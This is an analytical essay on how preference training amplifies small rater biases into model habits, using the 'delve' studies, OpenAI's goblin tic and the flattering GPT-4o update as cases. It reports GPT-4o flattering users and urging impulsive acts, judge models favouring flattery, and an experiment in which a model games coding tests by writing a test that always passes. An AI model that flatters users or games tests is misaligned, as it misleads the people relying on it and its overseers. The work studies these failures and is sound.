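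Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, give the standard statement of what RLHF then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is the model before this stage, usually the version after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving them. With a small β, the probabilities can move further for the same penalty.

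To find the best trade-off, imagine moving a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. For each unit moved, the average reward rises by r(A) − r(B). The penalty rises by β times the difference between ln(new probability / reference probability) for A and the same quantity for B. Moving more probability pays until the two amounts are equal, and at that point

new odds of A against B = reference odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

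Since this holds for every pair of answers,

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(r / β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

In theory, DPO amplifies preferences as much as RLHF does, because the two methods have the same ideal result. DPO treats β × ln(new probability / reference probability) as an answer's reward and fits it to the ratings with Bradley and Terry's formula.

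### What a 52.4% preference could do

In an experiment described below, people chose abstracts rich in certain words 52.4% of the time. The matching reward gap is ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. Suppose that one type of answer has this advantage over every other type, and that the reference model gives answers of that type 1% of the time. The ideal result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | New share of answers |
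|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% |

The raters' odds were about 1.10 to 1, and the formula raises them to the power 1/β, which is 50 when β is 0.02. The slight preference therefore grows like compound interest. This happens even when the method works correctly, because the raters do slightly prefer that type of answer and the method rewards the model for giving more of it.

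This is only an illustration. The people in the experiment chose between whole abstracts, so 52.4% doesn't measure the preference for any single word. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Real training also falls short of the ideal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same ideal to analyse agreement with users, and notes that real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that optimisation is imperfect. It still attributes the agreement to the raters' preferences, not to the reward model's failure to learn them.

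Developers often repeat the process by having the newly trained model write fresh answers, getting those judged, and training again. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the multipliers compound. At a β of 0.1, the 1% in the example would become 2.6% after one round, 6.5% after two, 15% after three and 32% after four.

Kim and colleagues found that over successive rounds of training, the mix of features a model's answers favoured moved steadily away from the mix in the original ratings, towards a few dominant features. They defined 25 features that might decide a rater's choice, such as clarity, conciseness and vividness, and used GPT-4o to infer which ones the answers favoured. The drift occurs partly because a rating records only which answer won. If most raters want clarity and some want vividness, the winners will mostly be clear, and later rounds will have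 fewer and fewer vivid answers to choose from.

### The search for the source of "delve"

Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) is the best-known test of whether raters cause a habit, in this case one of vocabulary. They first identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that GPT-3.5 used more than human scientists did and whose use had jumped for no obvious scientific reason. "Delves", for example, appeared in biomedical abstracts almost 70 times as often in 2024 as in 2020.

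OpenAI had not published its training data, so Juzek and Ward checked preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia instead. None of these used the 21 words nearly as often as GPT-3.5. They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to Llama 2. For the base model, human and GPT-3.5 abstracts were about equally predictable (1.62 and 1.63, where lower means more predictable). For the chat version, GPT-3.5's abstracts were clearly more predictable (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). This difference pointed to something in tuning, but not to a particular stage or specifically to the 21 words.

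Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. After exclusions, they had 607 relevant ratings. People leaned slightly towards the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In the half of the pairs where one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, people chose the other abstract about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they leaned slightly towards the abstracts with the words, but the difference was well within chance.

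Some participants may already have known "delve" as a mark of AI writing. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge a flaw in the materials. They had told GPT-3.5 to include particular words whether or not they suited the subject, so an abstract might contain "surpasses" even if the word didn't fit the research. A rater could reject such an abstract simply because it was worse.

### Choosing between abstracts

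Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, dealt with both problems. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from their first halves, and compared how often each version used each word:

| Word | Base, per million words | Tuned, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
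| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

The percentages make the change look more dramatic than it is. The base model wrote about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means it used "nuanced" only once or twice. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar. But the general pattern is solid. Earlier papers had named 32 words as typical of AI writing, and the tuned model used 28 of them more often than its base model did.

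For the second step, Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, so that they could choose among existing texts instead of forcing in words that didn't fit. They threw out every version that contained "delve" or another notorious word, and scored each remaining version by adding up how much tuning had increased the use of each of its words. Then they paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract, matched for length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences.

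Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. People chose the version with more of the words that models overuse 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward conclude that raters systematically prefer these words, and that learning from human feedback is at least partly responsible for the overuse.

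The statistical evidence is weaker than the main test's result (p < 0.01) implies, because that test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave up to 20 ratings and each pair received about 135. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero rather than from 50%, the rate expected by chance. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only about one and a half standard errors above chance. That would not normally count as significant.

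The results for "nuanced" also run against the explanation. People chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. With a β of 0.1 in the formula, a 46.6% preference would cut the odds of using the word to about a quarter, but the word became more than 80 times as common in Llama. People may have grown tired of "nuanced" by 2025, as they had of "delve", and Meta's raters may have judged it earlier. But the experiment doesn't show that people preferred the word with the largest increase, as the explanation requires.

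Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks. Such losses are common in online studies, but here they affect the argument. One explanation Juzek and Ward offer is that hurried raters skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality, and the study removed the people most likely to do this. The preference among real raters could therefore be stronger than 52.4%, or careless clicking could be so common that no preference remains.

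The tuned Llama had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so either step could explain its overused words. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the more likely cause because nobody had shown that the other steps lead to overused words. But if another model wrote the example answers for fine-tuning and overused "underscore", Llama could have picked up the habit from them even if no rater preferred the word. Outsiders can't separate the effects of the two steps in Llama, whereas OpenAI could consult its own records when its models began to mention goblins and, on another occasion, to flatter users.

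### Whether "delve" comes from African English

A popular explanation in 2024 for chatbots' frequent use of "delve" was that the word is more common in the English of the African workers, particularly Nigerians, who rate answers for AI companies. The journalist Alex Hern proposed it in the *Guardian*. If raters prefer answers that sound natural to them, training on their ratings could make chatbots use "delve" more often.

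In their first study, Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which collects samples from many countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any national variety. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of the samples contain only about a million words each. In biomedical abstracts from 2020, all the forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words. If ordinary English has a similar rate, a sample from a country where people used the word three times as often would contain about three examples, too few to distinguish from chance.

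The rating experiments don't support the theory either. The Indian participants disfavoured "delve". The mostly African participants never saw "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed it, and there was no comparison group from Britain or the United States. So the 52.4% can't show that African raters like these words more than other people do. A difference in how often people use these words also wouldn't be enough to support the theory, because people can use a word often in speech and still not favour an answer for containing it.

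Juzek and Ward suggest that raters' age could also explain the overused words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have sped up an existing change in the language. The task itself could also be the cause, if people everywhere rely on impressive words when they skim. None of these explanations has good evidence yet. The dialect theory is the most widely repeated, but the little testing done so far went against it.

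### Length, lists and agreement with the user

The evidence about ratings is better for features that are easier to notice than a single word. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find out which features raters prefer. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published helpfulness ratings and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a version of the rating formula in which each feature adds to or subtracts from an answer's score.

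With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. In the idealised calculation with a β of 0.1, even a six-point advantage would raise a type of answer from 1% to about 10% of responses.

Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to test how training affects "mimicry", which they measured as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Mimicry fell when the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, but rose when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Agreement is only one of many things that a reward model scores, so an answer that agrees with the user may lose on accuracy or detail. The calculation above assumes that these other differences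 cancel out, and here they evidently didn't.

Ratings can strengthen a model's tendency to agree, but some of this sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. This fits Gupta, Zhang and Jin's finding that about 200 ordinary example answers were enough to make a base model give way to misleading remarks in chat.

Later work has studied the preferences of people and reward models separately, and the two often differ. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, lists, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. To add jargon, for instance, it turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models and three general-purpose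 language models judged the same pairs.

On average across the features, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to prefer it (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people also liked lists, so the models mostly agreed with them.

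The data used to train those reward models may help explain the difference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Under the formula with a β of 0.1, these preferences would raise the share of answers with jargon from 1% to about 6%, and the share with lists from 1% to 86%. Yet people liked answers with jargon less when jargon was the only difference. One explanation is that knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms, so raters chose them for their knowledge and the reward model learned to reward the terms. If so, a model can acquire a habit that its raters would have rejected had they been asked about it directly.

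When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may do better. When such judges supply the preference data, a new assistant can learn their preference for flattery without input from a human rater.

Length bias has been documented the longest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers the published evidence that longer answers win slightly more often than shorter ones in preference data, and that RLHF greatly amplifies this imbalance. Reward models may also favour bold text, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may also judge an answer partly by how quickly it arrives.

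Developers try to correct for the bias towards length, with mixed success. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where a correct solution can be brief or padded. An older reward model favoured padding, while some leading newer ones overcorrected and penalised it. Suppressing one feature can also push training towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* names agreement with the user and a confident tone as the most likely replacements for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the rejected one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

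It isn't always clear what should be corrected. Some questions deserve a long answer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods of removing length bias that more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer. Similarly, *compar:IA* notes that in votes on open-ended questions, a bias towards a style is hard to separate from a real preference for it. A person may reasonably prefer the answer with a list in each of ten comparisons and still dislike an assistant that puts everything in lists, an objection that ratings of single answers can't capture.

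### A preference for familiar text

One explanation for the loss of variety after tuning, proposed in 2025, is that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, a tendency known as typicality bias. This explanation doesn't require a preference for particular words or formats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typicality bias as a problem with the preference data and not purely with the training method.

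The formula shows what such a preference would do. Suppose that, among equally good answers, an answer's reward rises by α × ln(reference probability), so that text the reference model finds more probable scores a little higher. Substituting this into the ideal result gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, training squares every probability and rescales the results. Suppose that, in the earlier task of naming a random butterfly, the reference model names one species 10% of the time and ninety others 1% of the time each. After squaring, the favourite's share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 90 × 0.0001), or about 53%. The favourite came from the model's earlier training, and it became dominant through raters' general preference for familiar answers, though no rater preferred that butterfly in particular. This would fit what Vo and colleagues found in Olmo 3: some of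 the model's favourite answers were present from pretraining, but many more appeared during tuning.

The same proposal included a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers, for example five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this restores variety, tuning has made the less familiar answers harder to elicit without removing them from the model. It can't restore all the lost variety, however, because in the story experiments described earlier, tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models even when asked for several at once.

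Models that act as judges may also prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews one study in which a judge seemed to prefer its own writing but actually preferred text it found easy to predict, and another in which a judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style to less predictable human work. However, the paper's own main result is that later training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed how much the model, as a judge, favoured predictable writing. This preference may therefore come mostly from pretraining.

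A preference for typical text can't explain every habit. The base Llama almost never wrote "nuanced", so this preference should have made the word even rarer. The unusual word combinations in the newest models are also hard to explain this way. The preference explains repeated plots and stock names better than it explains strange vocabulary, which must have another source.

### Habits that no rater asked for

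Training with checkable tasks removes the rater, but the mathematics is otherwise the same. If two answers are equally correct but one gets a higher reward for any reason, training will shift the model towards it. The length penalty worked this way in the experiment by Clark and colleagues mentioned earlier.

Researchers trained a small tuned model, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Given "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the event, "a book" as the object and "the kids" as the recipients, the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids", and a program accepted either version. Other descriptions let it choose between "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong", or between "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". In each of these three choices,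 one version was one token shorter. A fourth choice, between "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", served as a control because both versions are the same length.

The reward was 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for an incorrect one, minus a penalty, λ, for every token. The instructions said nothing about being brief. For two correct sentences that differ by one token, the ideal result is

new odds of the shorter = reference odds × exp(λ / β)

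The largest penalty, 0.1 per token, gives the shorter sentence an advantage of 0.1, almost exactly the reward gap implied by a 52.4% preference among raters. With the β of 0.04 that Clark and colleagues used in half their runs, this advantage would multiply the shorter sentence's odds by about 12.

The experiment covered every combination of four penalty levels (including zero) and two values of β, with three runs of each, for 24 runs in total. With β at 0.04, the model used the shorter versions more often as the penalty rose. With β at zero, nothing held the model near its starting point, and even the smallest nonzero penalty, 0.01 per token, made it drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. People, by contrast, use both versions and tend to keep "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

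The training method helps explain why such a small penalty can matter so much. For each description, the model wrote 16 sentences, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Once all 16 are correct, their scores differ only because of length, so training reinforces sentences based on length alone. Many developers also divide the scores by the spread within the group. Clark and colleagues left this step out because it would have made tiny differences in length count as much as real differences in quality.

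With no length penalty and β at zero, the three runs' final preference for the shorter version ranged from 0% to 100%, even though the reward favoured neither version. Training seems to have drifted towards whichever version it happened to reinforce early on. So a model can develop a fixed habit that neither a rater nor the reward favours, and a second run could produce the opposite habit, much as bias scores varied between seeds in the cross-tuning experiment.

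The habit spread only slightly beyond the phrases used in training, to "that" after "sure" and "so". Of four less closely related choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only when β was zero. The model did not switch from passive to active sentences, although this would usually have saved two tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can make a small model's grammar denser, but not that length penalties produced the stacked nouns and odd verbs of the newest assistants.

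*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent model from Xiaomi, describes one such penalty. When enough of the model's attempts at a task succeed, the penalty lowers the reward for successful attempts that run longer than a reference length. The developers found that it limited the growth of the model's output and helped the model generalise. But a model working on a hard problem can save far more tokens by cutting reasoning steps than by leaving out the word "that", so it is unclear how much the penalty affects the model's grammar.

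## Two habits that OpenAI traced to its own training

Unlike the researchers who studied "delve", OpenAI had its own training records when it investigated two other habits. It traced one, frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward for playful language. It was much less sure what caused the other, the flattery that led it to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Where the goblins appeared

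The main source for the goblin case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026). After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

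OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. Its text gives no absolute rates, so the 175% rise could have started from a very low rate. For example, a word that goes from 4 uses per million replies to 11 has risen by 175%.

The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time the researchers found where they clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". Its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Compared with the average response, the rates of mentions were

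Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7 times the average

everything else: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.34 times the average

Dividing the first by the second shows that Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other ChatGPT responses.

Because the gap is so large, the total depends heavily on how many people choose Nerdy. If Nerdy's share of responses had grown from nothing to 2.5% while the rates stayed the same, mentions across ChatGPT would have almost tripled without any change in the model. OpenAI doesn't say how Nerdy's share changed over time, so users' choices could have caused some of the early rise.

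OpenAI argues that if goblins had simply been popular on the internet, mentions of them would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT. I don't think their concentration in the nerdy personality is enough to rule out that explanation. A model that read about goblins mainly in discussions of fantasy games might mention them more when told to be nerdy, and people who choose that personality may talk about such games more often. But the researchers did learn from the clustering which part of training to examine.

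### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward signal. The researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The Nerdy signal stood out from the others because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

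OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If the signal had no real tendency to favour creatures and the datasets were independent, a share at least this high would occur about 1.3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. So the tendency was probably real, but we don't know its size, which determines how far training would amplify it.

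The audit also doesn't show whether the word itself caused the higher score. An answer with a goblin in it is probably livelier in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward liveliness. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with an ordinary word and scored the answer again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon, but it doesn't report doing so.

Training would have made mentions of goblins more common whether the signal rewarded creature words specifically or liveliness in general, because it reinforces the whole answer. The distinction matters more for fixing the habit. If the signal rewarded liveliness, it probably also encouraged other words the model overuses, and a filter for creature words would miss them.

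### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that, as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The number of added mentions could still have been very different, since a rise from 78 to 156 and a rise from 1 to 2 are both a doubling.

This is roughly what we would expect if the habit transferred. A model uses the same weights with every system prompt, so training that raises its general tendency to write "goblin" could multiply a low rate and a high rate by about the same factor. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

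Parallel growth would also appear if something else in the same training run encouraged mentions of goblins everywhere, such as a second reward signal that favored whimsy less strongly than the Nerdy reward did. The audit makes this less likely, but OpenAI didn't publish the scores from its other signals. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still spread. OpenAI hasn't published such a test, and outsiders can't check the comparison because the answers and scores are private.

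Press accounts made the finding sound more complete than it was. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the Nerdy training "the culprit", and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) attributes the creature language to a single reward mechanism. OpenAI describes the reward as one of many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour.

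### When rewarded answers become training examples

A rewarded habit can also reach later models through their training data. A reward favours playful answers, some of which happen to mention goblins, so reinforcement learning makes the model write more answers like these. Developers then use some of the model's answers for the supervised fine-tuning of a later model, which mentions goblins more often even before its own reinforcement learning begins.

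Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary answers use the word "goblin" once per million words and that reward training always multiplies the rate by 2.75. If every new model starts from the original rate, each will finish at 2.75 per million. If each model instead learns its starting rate from its predecessor's answers, the increases will compound, and the first three models will finish at 2.75, about 7.6 and about 21 per million.

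Reusing answers could also separate the habit from the prompt that produced it. If developers reuse a Nerdy answer without the Nerdy instructions, the next model will learn it as an ordinary way to reply. *Open Character Training* leaves out its list of traits to produce this effect. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reused answers kept their original prompts.

When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified. These examples made a feedback loop possible, but the search doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them. The reward may also have contributed, because the model started training before OpenAI found the problem with it. Training one copy on the original data and another on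 filtered data would help separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward.

### An independent test of transfer

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads in small open models. They took ordinary requests from the public data for Tülu 3 and had Qwen3-4B answer them as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins. They then trained tuned versions of Qwen and Llama on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, using a different system prompt in each run, and counted the mentions of goblins under other prompts.

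How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under others. The habit spread much less when they trained it with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. Zhao and colleagues found that a habit generally spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

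At first sight, this counts against OpenAI's explanation, because a habit learned under a Nerdy prompt mostly stayed there. The results from a second experiment make the conflict look smaller. It used three special prompts and tested what happened when the model had already learned the goblin habit with no system prompt:

| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, special prompt | Answers with goblins, other prompts |
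|---|---|---|
| Special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the first row, the habit was about 160 times as common under the special prompt as elsewhere, which is in the same broad range as OpenAI's 78-fold gap. But 0.4% could still be a large proportional increase if the model almost never mentioned goblins before. A habit can therefore look confined when its rates with and without the prompt are compared, but widespread when its current rate is compared with its earlier one.

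The other two rows are relevant to the feedback loop. After the model had learned to mention goblins in ordinary answers, further training under a special prompt raised the rate of goblin mentions outside that prompt from 46.4% to 68.0%. Similarly, goblins in GPT-5.5's ordinary training data might have made it easier for a later reward to spread the habit. The comparison is loose because every training answer in the experiment contained a goblin and the models were far smaller than ChatGPT's.

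OpenAI's reward also worked through reinforcement learning, which may transfer differently. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving coding problems, but the model could also earn the reward by writing its own test that always passed. They trained it with a prompt describing an expert programmer. It learned to exploit this loophole in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% under a prompt telling it not to cheat. The experiment shows that a rewarded behaviour can spread almost completely beyond the prompt used in training, although the behaviour here was cheating rather than a verbal tic.

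### What happened after the discovery

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. The earlier figures imply that removing the personality would by itself cut goblin mentions by about two thirds, if Nerdy's users then got the same kind of replies as everyone else. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the model had lost the habit.

OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused examples.

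As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were plainly relevant. According to Engadget, OpenAI explained the instruction because it had attracted public interest. The company also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblin references.

An instruction can hide a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues tried to confine the habit to the training prompt by adding a penalty during training when the model changed how it answered with no system prompt. For the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, this reduced the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A similar penalty might let a developer give one personality its own vocabulary without affecting the others.

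OpenAI released the models described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, after it had found the cause, so counting how often they mention goblins would be a better test of the fix. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements of the newest models' verbal habits. It is therefore still unclear whether OpenAI eliminated the goblin habit or only stopped encouraging it.

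### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to explain a much more serious habit, sycophancy. An update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt the following Sunday night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

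OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred the second account, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

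That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

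Neither signal has to be faulty for this to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. The total reward depends on how much weight each signal has:

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Candid answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.14 |
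| 70% | 30% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.02 |

If two changes each move 10 points of weight to the thumbs signal, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Training can turn that slight advantage into a habit. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would not see the problem. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or scores, so this example shows only that its explanation is possible.

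OpenAI called its view an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers. That fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that matching a user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of a good rating. OpenAI also saw that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

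Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible. But the restoration reversed every change at once, so it can't show which one mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the update that each left out one change, and neither account reports such a comparison.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

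Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the tests used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

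The trial with users had a weakness because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn more approval should get better ratings whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI also looked at direct comparisons and usage, but a flattering model could do well on those too.

Later research supports this concern. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and others with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that validated them, so a company that relied on user satisfaction to choose between assistants would have chosen the more harmful one.

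After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and allow behaviour problems to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It had first promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help, but only with flattery that people tire of.

### Why goblins were easier to trace

"Goblin" is a rare word and easy to search for, so OpenAI could count its uses in each personality, divide answers to the same task into those with and without it, and check how each reward signal scored the two groups. OpenAI then ran the same search on the fine-tuning data. Because Nerdy answers were already labeled, the researchers could also compare them with the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

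Flattery can't be found by searching for a particular word. "You're right" is flattery only when the user is wrong, and a model can encourage a foolish plan without praising it. Detecting flattery therefore requires judging whether the model's agreement was justified. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with an automated audit, running about 4,000 investigations for each model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Such scores can show a change between models, but they depend on the auditor's judgment, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that earlier judge models favored flattery more than people did.

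OpenAI could link the flattery to a release within days, because it arrived with a single update that the company could reverse. It could not trace the flattery to one cause, though. The goblins built up over several models, and OpenAI thinks they may have started before GPT-5.1. The company took months to connect them to a particular reward.

Other developers have disclosed related problems. Wu and colleagues describe a September 2026 report in which Xiaomi diagnosed repeated tool calls in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, meaning identical requests for an action within a single response. Xiaomi had replaced the model two days before the report without changing its name in the service. The report measures only actions, so it doesn't show whether the model also repeats itself in prose. On its release page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic responds to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing and reports that the model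 now puts its main point earlier. As Wu and colleagues describe them, neither disclosure traces a writing habit to a specific reward the way OpenAI did with the goblins.

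## What outsiders cannot infer when tuning is undisclosed

OpenAI could search its training data for mentions of goblins, but researchers outside the company usually have only a model's answers, and very different kinds of training can produce the same answers. Reinhart and colleagues could not determine why GPT-4o's style differed from that of the tuned Llama 3 models, because the tuning was not publicly documented. They suggested that raters may have preferred different answers, or that the developers may have tuned the models on different tasks, such as summarisation.

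Itzhak and colleagues describe the same limit in their work on cognitive biases. Flan-T5 learned from language tasks, Mistral-Instruct from public datasets that its developer did not name, and OpenAI's models, as far as anyone knew, from requests paired with an assistant's replies. Any of these differences might explain why the models' scores differ. The researchers did not attribute GPT-4's lower belief bias scores to the mathematics problems that OpenAI had included in its training to improve its reasoning, because GPT-4 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

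### One difference, many causes

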